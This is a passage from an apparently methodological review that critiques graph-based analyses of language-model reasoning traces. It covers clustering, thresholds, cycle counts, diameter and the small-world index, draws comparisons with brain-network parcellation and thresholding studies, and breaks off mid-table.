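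The same study found that certain clusters became more common when an agent changed its preferred action, whether the change was for the better or for the worse. Visits to these clusters therefore seem to accompany revising a decision in general, which makes it hard to treat a return to one as a correction.

The best evidence for clustering comes from whole solutions. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve 3,800 maths problems and clustered the solutions by how active and how influential each part of the network was. Two language models then judged whether the most typical solutions in a cluster shared a specific approach, such as checking every case. The judges found a shared approach in 77–82% of the real clusters and in 6–11% of control sets drawn from other clusters. In seven of the eight models,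 asking for a different approach to the same problem tended to move the solution to another cluster, while rewording the problem usually kept it in the same one.

That is a serious test, and it makes sorting a model's internal activity by what the model is doing more plausible. It doesn't validate the clusters in a succession graph, because Goudarzi and colleagues used a different kind of vector and only one per solution. One of their other tests is much weaker. Their clusters had better silhouette scores than random groupings of the same sizes in every case, but K-means groups neighbouring points, so it would beat random groupings even on data with no structure.

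### Parcellation in brain research

Neuroscientists have a similar problem defining nodes. They divide the brain into regions using a map called a parcellation, but they have no agreed map. Published networks range from fewer than 100 regions to more than 10,000. In one set of whole-brain anatomical networks, the small-world index was 1.9 with about 100 regions and 53.6 with 4,000. All the networks still qualified as small-world, and different maps with the same number of regions gave similar values.

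Lacy and Robinson (2020), in *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures*, looked at two published brain networks. One had 54 regions and a clustering coefficient of 0.30. The other had 90 regions, kept a larger share of its possible connections, and had a coefficient of 0.53. Lacy and Robinson simulated a single brain in which nearby neurons were more likely to connect, and divided it up in both ways. They got 0.44 and 0.54, so the choices of regions and threshold alone reproduce a little under half of the gap. They consider the published 0.30 unreliable because a network that sparse starts to fragment. They also warn that a network of coarse regions can look small-world when the finer network underneath is not.

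*Impact of brain parcellation on prediction performance in models of cognition* suggests that using more regions does not always push an index the same way, which makes the effect harder to correct for. The choice of map significantly affected all six graph measures in the study, but not always in the same direction for anatomical and functional networks. One map with 166 regions gave high modularity (a strong tendency to split into communities) in the anatomical networks and low modularity in the functional ones.

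Small-worldness sometimes varies less with the level of detail than other measures do. In *Multi-Granularity Whole-Brain Segmentation Based Functional Network Analysis Using Resting-State fMRI*, it was the only one of seven measures that did not differ significantly between levels of detail. *The human brain connectome weighted by the myelin content* found that its small-world results were robust from 100 to 900 regions, although the location of the best-connected regions seemed to depend on the map. These findings are easier to reconcile with the jump from 1.9 to 53.6 given that a network can remain small-world while the value of its index changes, and that most studies use far fewer than 4,000 regions.

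Similarly, a comparison between two models' reasoning traces may still hold when K changes, even if the numbers themselves do not, so "93% of graphs have cycles" means little without the number of clusters. Traces are in one respect harder to compare than brains, because a brain map gives every participant the same regions, while each language model has its own hidden states, and cluster 15 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. The *SARL* method makes new clusters for every trace, so its nodes don't correspond even between two answers by the same model.

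### Checks on the nodes

The easiest check is to rerun the clustering with perhaps 20 random seeds and compare each trace's indices across the runs. If an index varies as much between seeds for one trace as it does between traces, it is mostly noise. In *SARL*, Wang and colleagues describe K-means as stable across runs, but they cluster the text embeddings of one trace at a time, and 200 clusters of hidden states may behave differently.

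Researchers should also vary K for every index they report, and try keeping the average number of steps per cluster equal across easy and hard questions. It is just as important to vary the segmenter by cutting the same traces at line breaks, at sentences and at discourse markers. The number of cycles will certainly change, but researchers should check whether the traces stay in roughly the same order. If a trace has the most cycles when cut into lines and an average number when cut into sentences, its rank depends more on the formatting than on the reasoning.

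People can test whether clusters mean anything by trying to name them, but it is important that they do so blind. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) named clusters after reading the steps in each, using labels such as "scenario description", "option evaluation" and "answer synthesis". The names are sensible, but readers who expect a theme can usually find one. These names also follow the usual order of a trace, so the clusters might partly record position. A stricter test would mix real clusters with random groups of steps, as Goudarzi and colleagues did for their language-model judges, and ask readers to name them without knowing which are real. A second group could then sort new steps using only the names. If they can't reproduce the clusters, the names don't describe them well.

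Researchers need to test separately whether clusters reflect topic, position or language. They can train a simple classifier to predict a step's cluster from the question's topic and the step's position in the trace, length, first word and language. If the predictions are nearly always right, differences in reasoning can explain little else about the clusters. Researchers also need to control for position when they link clusters to events. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* compared the sentences where an agent committed to an action with sentences from similar positions in the same decisions, so that a cluster that merely becomes common late in a trace would not be mistaken for a sign of commitment.

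Goudarzi and colleagues' rewording experiment would also work on single steps. Translating "multiply 4 by 3" into French or rephrasing it should leave it in the same cluster, but changing it to "subtract 3 from 4" should move it to a different one if the clusters are supposed to represent operations.

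## Defining edges and choosing thresholds

After choosing the nodes, researchers have to decide what joins them. Besides succession graphs, they use similarity graphs, which join steps, words or brain regions whose measured similarity passes a threshold, and dependency graphs, which join each step to the steps it relies on. They compute much the same indices on all three, although a path or a triangle means something different in each.

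### One trace drawn three ways

The seven-line trace about pens can illustrate all three graphs. The similarity graph can use a crude measure, such as a count of the nouns and numbers that two steps share, with "three" treated as 3. Steps 1 and 2 share "packs", 3 and 12, so their score is three. Steps 2 and 3 share only the number 4, so their score is one. The dependency graph has an arrow from each step to any later step that uses what the earlier step states.

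| Graph | Edges | Shortest path from the first step to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succession (nodes are clusters) | restating → multiplying or dividing; multiplying or dividing → subtracting; subtracting → checking; checking → multiplying or dividing; multiplying or dividing → concluding | 2 edges |
| Similarity (nodes are steps that share at least one item) | 1–2, 1–5, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4, 3–6, 3–7, 4–7, 5–6 | 3 edges |
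| Dependency (nodes are steps) | 1→2, 1→6, 2→3, 2→6, 3→4, 4→7 | 4 edges |

The dependency path follows the actual derivation through steps 2, 3 and 4, which calculate the number of packs, then the cost, then the change. Removing any edge on this path leaves the conclusion unsupported. The check in step 6 branches off the path, and step 5 has no edges because it only announces the check.

The shortest succession path goes from restating to multiplying to concluding. It omits the subtraction, which the answer requires. Its two edges also come from opposite ends of the trace, the first from the move between steps 1 and 2 and the second from the move between steps 6 and 7. A path in a succession graph may therefore combine moves that the trace never made in sequence. The diameter is the length of one such path.

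In a similarity path, each step resembles the next. Step 1 resembles step 2, which resembles step 3, which resembles step 7, but steps 1 and 7 share no noun or number. The edges don't depend on the order of the steps, so shuffling the seven lines would not change this graph.

Only the similarity graph has a threshold, and a small change to it has a large effect. If two steps must share two items instead of one to be connected, the number of edges drops from eleven to six. Steps 1, 2 and 6 then form one triangle, steps 3, 4 and 7 form another, and step 5 has no edges. Step 1 is no longer connected to step 7 by any path, and every step that still has neighbours has the highest possible clustering coefficient.

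### Why similarity graphs are full of triangles

The clustering coefficient measures how abundant triangles are, as *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* explains, and graphs built from correlations contain many triangles whatever the data. If region A's activity correlates strongly with B's, and B's with C's, then A and C can't be unrelated. The smallest correlation they can have is

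$$\rho_{AC} \ge \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}.$$

If both known correlations are 0.8, the minimum correlation between A and C is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The same answer follows from geometry, because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of measurements (after subtracting each list's average). A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If A and C are each within 37 degrees of B, they are at most about 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of 74 degrees is about 0.28.

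If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C do too, and A and C are related only through B, then the correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who draws an edge wherever the correlation exceeds 0.6 will get a triangle from a chain. Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore showed in 2012 that real correlations of this kind lie well above the minimum the other two correlations allow, and that even unconnected processes yield correlation networks that look small-world. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, which relays their result, found that measuring pairs one at a time also makes paths look too short. The small-world index divides clustering by path length, so false triangles and shortened paths both raise it.

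*Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* tested estimation methods on four types of simulated network whose true structure was known. Pairwise correlations gave a small-world index well above the true value for all four types, including those that were not small worlds. Adding observations did not help, and even seemed to raise the index. More cautious statistical estimates came closer to the true value.

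Cosine similarity between text embeddings or hidden states has the same property, because it too is the cosine of an angle. Succession edges lack this property. The pens trace moves from restating to multiplying and from multiplying to subtracting, but never directly between restating and subtracting, so the method adds no edge between those two.

### Three ways to set the threshold

Van Wijk and colleagues describe three common policies for turning a table of similarities into a graph. The simplest is to use the same threshold, such as 0.6, for everyone. Some researchers set it where a correlation becomes statistically significant, some where it gives a convenient number of edges, and others at the highest value that keeps the network connected. Whichever value they choose, a person whose brain regions correlate more strongly overall gets more edges. Comparing two people's graphs therefore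 partly compares their overall correlation strength, even if the pattern of connections is the same. Repeating the comparison at many thresholds doesn't solve this, because the person with stronger correlations has more edges at all of them.

Another policy is to fix the mean degree by adjusting the threshold separately for each network. Every network then has the same number of edges, but the edges differ in quality. The researcher has to include correlations that are probably noise to reach that number in a weakly connected brain, and has to leave out real connections to stay within it in a strongly connected one.

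Fixing the density is equivalent to fixing the average degree when all the networks have the same number of nodes. Otherwise, a fixed density gives larger networks a higher average degree. At 10% density, each node has about 9 neighbours on average in a network of 90 regions and about 26 in a network of 264. Van Wijk and colleagues also considered keeping all the similarities as weights without a threshold, but then differences in the weights affect the measures instead.

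The choice of threshold can determine what a study finds. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) used 146 recordings of electrical brain activity and raised the threshold in one-point steps, removing from 1% to 99% of the connections. With one measure of synchronization, men had a significantly higher small-world index than women at low thresholds and a significantly lower one at high thresholds. Values of some clustering coefficients were negatively correlated between thresholds, so people who ranked high at one threshold tended to rank low at another.

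Correlations with intelligence can change sign in the same way. *Revealing Structural Brain-Cognition Relationships in Children* compared two methods of deriving edges from brain structure. Transitivity, a close relative of the clustering coefficient, had a slight positive correlation with IQ under one method and a negative correlation under the other. The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node's connections are spread across communities. Under both methods, the size and direction of its correlation with IQ varied with network density.

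Some researchers choose the threshold at which the network looks most like a small world. In *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) noted that there is no definitive criterion for choosing a threshold, and chose a density that made their networks small-world. This was a minor problem for their study because they were testing a different measure and repeated their main analysis at other densities. The same choice would be circular in a study that reported small-worldness as a finding.

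### The same brains with ten thresholds and with thirty-five

Langer, Pedroni and Jäncke (2013), in *The Problem of Thresholding in Small-World Network Analysis*, demonstrated a less obvious mistake. Their data came from 74 male students who had taken Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and had their brain activity recorded at rest. They excluded students who scored exactly at the median, which left a high-IQ group of 25 and a low-IQ group of 34. They then averaged the connections among 84 brain regions within each group to produce one network per group.

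One network per group is not enough for an ordinary statistical test. Some brain studies had got round this by applying many thresholds to the two networks and treating each result as a separate observation. Langer and colleagues did the same with 10, 15 and 35 thresholds over the same range:

| Thresholds | p-value for the difference in clustering | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.42 |
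| 15 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
| 35 | 0.00003 | 0.47 |

The brains were the same each time and the size of the difference barely changed, but the apparent number of observations grew. Similarly, measuring one Dutch person and one Belgian 35 times each could produce a highly significant difference without showing that the two nations differ.

The method also produced false differences between groups. Langer and colleagues generated random numbers for 84 regions in each of 60 imaginary people and split the people into two groups. With ten thresholds, the groups did not differ significantly. With 50 thresholds from the top of the range, one group had significantly more edges, higher clustering and shorter paths, but with 50 from the middle, all three differences were significant in the opposite direction.

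They then repeated the analysis by shuffling the real students between the two groups 1,000 times and counting how often chance produced a difference as large as the observed one. The high-IQ group still had higher clustering (p < 0.001) and shorter paths (p = 0.004), and comparing individual students' networks gave similar results. The random data no longer showed a difference. The intelligence finding therefore held in this sample, although the method others had been using was not a valid test of it.

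The surviving results may still not reflect a difference in small-world structure. Langer and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.85 for these tests, and the high-IQ students had significantly more edges, which by itself tends to raise clustering and shorten paths. A simpler interpretation is that the high-IQ students' brain regions were more strongly synchronized overall, with no difference in how the connections were arranged.

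### Small worlds and intelligence

The same students had featured in a 2012 paper by Langer, Pedroni and others, which linked higher scores on Raven's test to higher clustering and shorter paths. That paper is an important source for the idea that a small-world brain is an intelligent one, but van den Heuvel and colleagues had already found shorter paths in people with higher IQs in a 2009 study of 19 people, though no link with clustering. Two later studies, of 29 and 54 people, found no link between IQ and global efficiency, which is high when paths are short.

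Samples of this size can easily miss a real effect or produce a false one. Kruschwitz, Waller and colleagues (2018), in *General, crystallized and fluid intelligence are not associated with functional global network*, tried to replicate the 2009 result with 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. They built networks with between 100 and 21,637 nodes to check whether the parcellation mattered. No global measure was significantly associated with intelligence, and the strongest explained about 1% of the variation. They suggested that small samples and a preference for publishing positive results could have produced the earlier findings.

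*Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to four datasets totaling more than 2,000 people. Instead of a threshold, it used an algorithm that chooses each person's edges by balancing the network's efficiency against the extra connections it needs. In all four datasets, general intelligence had no significant association with global efficiency or with small-world propensity, an index that compares a network with both a random graph and a regular lattice. Intelligence correlated weakly with clustering in two datasets, at about 0.1. In one of these, the Human Connectome Project, the correlation appeared in the first scan of the day but not in the second.

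Metzen and colleagues also tested whether the measures were stable. Small-world propensity had a reliability of only 0.26 between two scans on the same day, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reliability that low would shrink a correlation to about half its true strength, so they could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a moderate one. A true correlation of 0.3 would still have appeared as roughly 0.15, which is easy to detect in a sample of 1,000. When they divided a single scan into its odd and even time points, the two halves agreed almost perfectly. The index seems to measure something real about the brain during a particular scan, but much of what it measures has changed by the next one.

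*Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) describes a still larger study, by Molloy, Sripada and colleagues, that supports the same conclusion. It included 5,937 children and 847 adults. None of the nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness, had a meaningful relationship with cognitive ability. However, 15 of 16 measures of individual regions did in the children, and the patterns largely held in the adults. Together, the regional measures had 36–39% of the predictive power of a model that used every connection. The connections therefore carry information about ability that is lost when it is averaged into one number for the whole brain.

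These null results all concern functional networks, whose edges are correlations in activity, and mostly brains at rest. *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome* found positive associations between cognitive ability and global measures of structural networks, whose edges represent physical connections. Networks recorded while people solve problems might also behave differently. But the large samples give almost no support to the claim, which others have borrowed, that a more small-world functional network is associated with higher intelligence.

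### Attention heads as a small world

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite the 2012 brain study as motivation but do not discuss the failed replications. Their nodes are attention heads, the components in each layer of a model that determine which earlier words the layer draws on. They recorded every head's activity on 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning, measured how closely each pair of heads varied together, and joined the most similar 25% of pairs. The result is a similarity graph of the model's parts, so it contains no reasoning steps and gives one index for the whole model, not one for each trace.

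The small-world index here is the product of clustering and efficiency, each measured relative to random graphs in which every head keeps its number of neighbours. Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's loss on the correct answers, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to each word. Across six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the index rose from 0.92 to 1.82 on the easiest questions as the loss fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The six models rank in the same order on both measures, which would have a 1 in 720 chance of happening if the measures were unrelated.

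The trouble is that this is also the order of the models' sizes, with a tie between the two 8-billion-parameter models. As with the four distilled models in the hidden-state study, anything that grows with size would produce the same ranking. Huang and colleagues therefore also followed a single model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. These are the results for the easiest questions:

| Training step | Loss per token | Small-world index |
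|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 11,000 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 30,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 65,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 113,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 143,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 |

This is a better comparison, because the number of heads and the density stay the same throughout, so neither can explain the rise. But many things change steadily during training, and seven snapshots of one run are not independent observations, just as results at 35 thresholds on the same data are not. If small-world organization supported reasoning, one would also expect the index and the loss to move together more closely. Between steps 30,000 and 71,000, the loss fell by 60% while the index hardly moved, and the index then made its next big jump while the loss barely changed.

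The smallest Llama model's index was also below 1, the usual cut-off for a small world, as was Pythia's for most of its training. Where the index exceeds 1, some of the excess could come from the triangles that correlation creates, because the random graphs used for comparison have the same degrees but don't tend to form triangles in this way.

Huang and colleagues tried a range of densities and chose 25% because it was a consistent setting for comparing the index across model families. This is a reasonable way to choose one density, but given the reversals that Adamovich and colleagues found, the results at the other densities matter just as much.

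The pruning experiment is much stronger evidence. Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute it needs. Huang and colleagues divided the graph into communities of similar heads. In one Llama model, they found that the heads with the most influence on the loss more often had connections concentrated in a few communities (89%, against 37% of the other heads). They then pruned those heads, and layers containing many of them, more lightly.

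Using the graph to distribute the cuts beat two rival methods for all six models, two pruning methods and two levels of severity. With 70% of its weights removed, Llama 3 8B averaged 37.9% on a set of general tests, compared with 35.9% for the best rival and 27.6% when every part of the model was pruned equally. Because using the graph to guide pruning produced better models, the graph must contain useful information about which parts of a model matter. Few graph studies of brains or reasoning traces have passed a similar test.

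The result supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, though. The pruning used the roles of individual heads, not the small-world index of the whole network. Most of the benefit came from choosing which layers to spare. The pruned Qwen3 8B did far worse when Huang and colleagues used only the scores for individual heads than when they used only the scores for layers. They tested reasoning after pruning by checking whether the model's answers to grid puzzles had at least the right shape. The method did better on all six tasks, but often by less than the variation between runs.

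The pruned models include a counterexample to the main claim. After ordinary pruning of half the weights, Llama 3.2 3B had a slightly higher small-world index than Qwen3 14B (0.84 against 0.80) but scored lower on the general tests (45.5% against 57.1%). Petrova reports similar results for the brain, where measures of individual parts were informative and the one-number summary was much less so.

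### Semantic hops

In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) built graphs whose nodes are the tokens of a Wikipedia passage. An edge joins two tokens if the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds a fixed threshold. Sayeedi picked the two least related words in each passage and counted the edges, or "semantic hops", between them. In one illustration, a path of five hops leads from "mosquito" to "jailbreak" through words such as "virus". At a threshold of 0.81, paths in a deep layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 4.93 hops, which Sayeedi interprets as proof that language models organize concepts into small worlds.

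A small-world network has high clustering as well as short paths, but Sayeedi reports no clustering coefficients and no comparison with random graphs. The paths aren't especially short either. They average 4.93 edges in passages of 150 to 300 tokens, while the average path in a random graph of 200 nodes with five neighbours each has only about three. The 4.93 average also leaves out the 92.5% of pairs that had no path between them at that threshold.

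A fixed threshold is most misleading for the main finding, that early layers leave the words unconnected and deep layers suddenly connect them. Hidden states in deeper layers tend to point in more similar directions, so more pairs will pass the 0.81 threshold whatever the words mean, and a graph with enough edges will always be connected. Van Wijk and colleagues' warning applies here. Keeping the same density in every layer would show whether the arrangement of the connections changes or just their number.

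Sayeedi also reports that 7.5% of word pairs were connected in one analysis and 92.4% in another, although both used the same model, layer and threshold. The 92.4% figure and its accompanying average of 3.42 hops also appear as the results of an experiment on a different dataset. Until someone explains this, it is hard to rely much on any of the numbers.

Sayeedi tried to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied documents don't support, by counting hops between names in the document and names in the model's answer. The hop measures ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a sound one 89% of the time, compared with 74% for a measure of the model's own uncertainty. Performance was close to guessing at thresholds below 0.60 and fell off quickly above 0.85. A detector that needs such careful tuning could still be useful, but only if it works at a threshold chosen on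 other data. It should also beat simply measuring how similar the answer's names are to the closest words in the document, which requires no graph.

### Hidden thresholds in succession graphs

Succession graphs avoid much of this because they have no similarity threshold and don't fill in triangles automatically. A milder version of the triangle problem could return if a model's hidden states change only slightly from one step to the next. Consecutive steps would then fall into neighbouring clusters, and two clusters close to a third would tend to be close to each other, so triangles would form more often than the reasoning alone would explain.

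The number of clusters, K, works like a threshold because it controls how similar two steps must be to share a node. Loosely related steps share a node when K is small, but as K grows, only near-duplicates do. Using the same K for every trace therefore resembles using a fixed threshold. A long trace has more transitions among the same clusters, so it tends to have more edges, just as a strongly synchronized brain does under a fixed threshold.

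The square-root rule for K in *SARL* resembles a fixed density. A trace of 100 steps has 45 possible pairs of clusters and 99 moves, and one of 400 steps has 190 pairs and 399 moves, so both have about two moves for each possible edge. The rule shares the drawback that van Wijk and colleagues found in fixed quotas. It forces different kinds of step into the same few clusters when a trace is short and varied, and splits steps that belong together when a trace is long and repetitive.

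A minimum step length, such as the 100 characters in Banfi and colleagues' parser, is another hidden threshold. Merging the lines of the pens trace until every piece met that minimum would turn steps 1 to 4 into one step and steps 5 to 7 into another. The graph would have at most one edge and no cycle. The rule would change traces written in long paragraphs much less, so two models that reason alike could end up with different graphs. Rules for discarding immediate repeats or rare transitions also determine which edges remain.

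Langer and colleagues' result about counting thresholds applies fully here. Minegishi and colleagues found reassuring agreement across layers and values of K, but all of it comes from the same traces, so it doesn't increase the sample size. The number of independent questions and models limits what a significance test can show, however many graphs researchers draw from them.

The same remedy works here. To test whether right and wrong answers have different graphs, a researcher can shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the traces for each question, recompute the difference at every value of K and every minimum step length, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real difference stands out only at its most favorable value of K, the shuffled data will often show a difference just as large at some value of K.

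## Computing cycles, diameter and the small-world index

Once a trace is represented as a path through clusters, a reader can compute the three indices by hand if the graph is small. This is useful because the results depend on choices that are easy to miss in the formulas, such as the unit of distance.

### The formulas

Minegishi and colleagues define the cycle count as the largest number of repeat visits to any one cluster, ignoring immediate repeats. For the diameter, they give each edge a length, which is the straight-line distance between the centres of the two clusters it joins:

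$$w_{ij} = \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert_2 .$$

The distance d(u, v) is the total length of the shortest route from cluster u to cluster v. They find these routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outwards from each starting node, and take the longest:

$$\text{diameter} = \max_{u}\,\max_{v \neq u}\, d(u,v).$$

Pairs with no route between them don't count.

The small-world index needs two averages. If node *i* has $n_i$ neighbours, and $e_i$ edges run between those neighbours, its clustering coefficient is

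$$C_i = \frac{e_i}{n_i(n_i-1)/2}.$$

C is the average of $C_i$ over nodes with at least two neighbours, and L is the average of d(u, v) over all pairs with a route. The index compares both with their approximate values in a random graph that has the same number of nodes, N, and the same mean degree, k:

$$C_{\text{rand}} = \frac{k}{N-1}, \qquad L_{\text{rand}} = \frac{\ln N}{\ln k}, \qquad S = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}.$$

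The first approximation holds because two neighbours of a node in a random graph are as likely to be connected as any other pair, so the graph's clustering equals its density. The second holds because, if every node has k neighbours, about k nodes lie one edge from a given node and about k² lie two edges away, so the count reaches N after roughly ln N / ln k edges.

### Where the index comes from

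The idea of a small-world network goes back to the Watts–Strogatz model of 1998. The model starts with a ring of nodes, each joined to its nearest neighbours, and then moves each edge to a random new target with probability p. The network has high clustering and long paths when p is 0, and low clustering and short paths when p is 1. In between, a few random shortcuts shorten the paths but leave most of the clustering intact.

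For some years, researchers could use this only to label a network as small-world or not. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, turned the label into a number, S, which they had first proposed for comparing models of neuroanatomy. They tested S on Watts–Strogatz networks of 1,000 nodes, where it peaked at intermediate values of p, as expected. They also introduced the usual cut-off of 1, but when S fell between 1 and 3, they compared the network with 1,000 random graphs to check whether chance could explain the result.

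They warn that small networks don't reliably qualify and that the result can depend on the definition of clustering. One definition averages over nodes, as above, and another uses the share of connected triples that close into triangles. A freshwater food web with 92 nodes scored 1.7 with triangles and 0.74 with the average over nodes, so it was a small world only by the triangle definition.

### A seven-step example

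Suppose a trace visits clusters A, B, C, A, D, E, F in that order, and every edge has length 1. The trace returns to A once, so its cycle count is one. Its graph has six nodes and six edges, so the mean degree is 2.

A's neighbours are B, C and D. Of the three pairs they form, only B and C share an edge, so A's clustering coefficient is 1/3. B and C each have two neighbours that share an edge, so their coefficients are 1. D and E have coefficients of 0, and F is excluded because it has only one neighbour. The average over the five remaining nodes is 0.467.

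These are the shortest distances when paths follow the arrows:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | no route | no route | no route | – | 1 | 2 |
| E | no route | no route | no route | no route | – | 1 |
| F | no route | no route | no route | no route | no route | – |

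The diameter is 5, from B to F. The 18 distances add up to 40, so L is 2.22. The random-graph values are 2/5 = 0.4 for clustering and ln 6 / ln 2 = 2.58 for path length. The index is therefore

$$S = \frac{0.467/0.4}{2.22/2.58} \approx 1.36.$$

One return in seven steps is enough to pass the usual small-world threshold. The pens trace has an even higher S, about 1.9, although the problem is school arithmetic and the trace contains only one check.

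The return also shortens the diameter. If the trace had gone to a new cluster instead of back to A, the diameter would have been 6. A trace's diameter is at most the total distance it travels between clusters, and equals that distance if the trace never returns to a cluster. Most of the base model's graphs have no cycles, so when the distilled model's graphs have both more cycles and larger diameters, the distilled model must be making more or longer moves between clusters. Possible reasons include broader exploration and longer output.

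### One return can give 1.36 or zero

The clustering coefficient depends entirely on triangles, and a single return makes a triangle only if it takes exactly three moves. All three traces below have seven steps, six clusters and one return:

| Path | Moves before the return | Cycle count | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A C D E F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A B C A D E F | 3 | 1 | 1.36 |
| A B C D A E F | 4 | 1 | 0 |

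A model that rechecks a calculation after two intervening steps therefore gets a high small-world index, while one that rechecks it after three gets zero. This difference seems irrelevant to the quality of the reasoning. The effect is less stark in long traces, where several returns can combine to form triangles, but still only some returns affect S.

A graph without a cycle has no triangles, so its S is always zero. S therefore partly measures the same thing as the share of graphs with cycles. On AIME 2024, at 90% depth, the average S in Minegishi and colleagues' results is 0.24 for the distilled model and 0.04 for the base model, a sixfold difference. But 93% of the distilled model's graphs have a cycle, compared with 33% of the base model's. If the averages include the zeros, dividing each by the share of graphs with a cycle gives an average S among those graphs of about 0.26 for the distilled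 model and 0.12 for the base model, roughly a twofold difference.

### The unit problem

Humphries and Gurney measure path length by counting edges, and ln N / ln k estimates the same count for a random graph. In Minegishi and colleagues' formulas, L adds up distances between hidden states, while L_rand still counts edges. Multiplying every distance by a constant therefore changes the ratio L / L_rand.

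If every hidden state in the seven-step example were multiplied by ten, k-means would find the same clusters and the trace would follow the same path through them. But the diameter would rise from 5 to 50 and L from 2.22 to 22.2, while L_rand would stay at 2.58. S would fall from 1.36 to about 0.136, and the graph would no longer count as a small world.

Even one long edge can do this. If the move from A to D covers a distance of 5 and every other edge still has length 1, L rises to 4.22. The table gives the result alongside some other variations on the same seven steps:

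| How S is calculated | S |
|---|---|
| As above, with every edge of length 1 | 1.36 |
| Path lengths ignore the arrows | 1.46 |
| Clustering averages over all six nodes, with F as zero | 1.13 |
| The edge from A to D has length 5 | 0.71 |
| Every edge has length 10 | 0.14 |

The published values of S probably avoid this problem, because they don't seem to follow the published formula. The study's diameters reach the thousands, so average path lengths in the same unit should be at least in the hundreds. With 200 clusters, L_rand can't be much above 8 for a trace that visits more than two of them. L divided by L_rand should therefore be large, but it stays within about 1.5 on the study's plot for AIME 2024 at 90% depth. Minegishi and colleagues almost certainly used a different unit for this part of the analysis. They may have counted edges, which would be fine, or rescaled the distances,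 in which case S depends on how they did it. The script behind the plot would show which method they used.

Anyone who implements the formula as printed will get an index that depends on the scale of their vectors. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025), which also analyses reasoning traces, takes its graph features from Minegishi and colleagues. Its description of S combines path lengths from a weighted graph with the same ln N / ln k.

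There are good reasons to include distances in the index. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, object that the usual small-world measures neglect connection strength, one of two faults their alternative index is meant to correct. In a reasoning trace, a move between two nearly identical clusters is arguably a smaller step than a move between distant ones. But distances must be measured in the same unit in the real and random networks. *Small Worldness in Dense and Weighted Connectomes*, which applies S to brain networks, describes it as a ratio of two ratios, each comparing a quantity in the real network with the same quantity in random networks.

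A researcher can do that by counting edges throughout, or by giving the random graphs the same edge lengths as the real one and measuring their paths directly. Dividing L by the average edge length is a quick approximation. In the example where every edge has length 10, this restores S to 1.36. In the example with one long edge, it gives 1.19, which still reflects that edge but no longer depends on the unit.

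### Why diameters grow with depth

The diameter also depends on the scale of the hidden states, because its formula does not normalize for it. Larger values in later layers could therefore explain the growth with depth that Minegishi and colleagues attribute to broader exploration.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the vector it receives, so hidden states often get longer as they pass through the layers. However, adding the same vector to every hidden state could make them all longer without changing the distances between cluster centres. The explanation therefore also requires the hidden states to spread apart, as they would if they all grew by the same factor.

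Minegishi and colleagues' plots favour this explanation. They show path length relative to a random graph at five depths, with values extending to about 2 at 10% depth and about 1.5 at 90%. By this measure, routes don't seem to become longer with depth, although the diameters for the same questions do. The ranges are only a rough guide, since they show the extremes and not the averages. Changes in the clusters could also affect the diameters. On GSM8K, the share of the distilled model's graphs with cycles falls from 80% at the shallowest layer to 50% at 70% depth, and a trace with fewer returns tends to have a longer diameter even when it is counted in edges. But the share rises to 61% at 90% depth, and the diameters keep growing.

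Researchers could settle this by reporting the diameter in edges at each layer, or by dividing the diameter by the average distance between cluster centres in that layer. If the growth disappears, it came from the scale of the vectors. If some of it remains, the trace takes a longer route through the clusters in later layers, and exploration becomes a more plausible interpretation.

The same check would help with the trend across model sizes. Larger models usually have more numbers in each hidden state, and Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences across all of them. If the typical difference per number stays the same, two steps will be twice as far apart when there are four times as many numbers. Some of the increase in diameter with model size could therefore reflect wider vectors, which makes it risky to compare raw diameters between models of different widths.

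### Differences between the text and the code

Minegishi and colleagues include Python code for the indices in an appendix and call it a "sketch". The code differs from the definitions in their text in ways that change the results.

Instead of finding the most revisited cluster, the code stops at the first one that appears a second time and counts the visits to that. It leaves out immediate repeats when it builds the edges, but not when it looks for cycles, so two consecutive steps in one cluster count as a return unless someone has already removed the duplicates. The pens trace is an example, because its second and third steps are both in "multiplying or dividing":

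| Trace | Cycle count in the text | Cycle count in the code |
|---|---|---|
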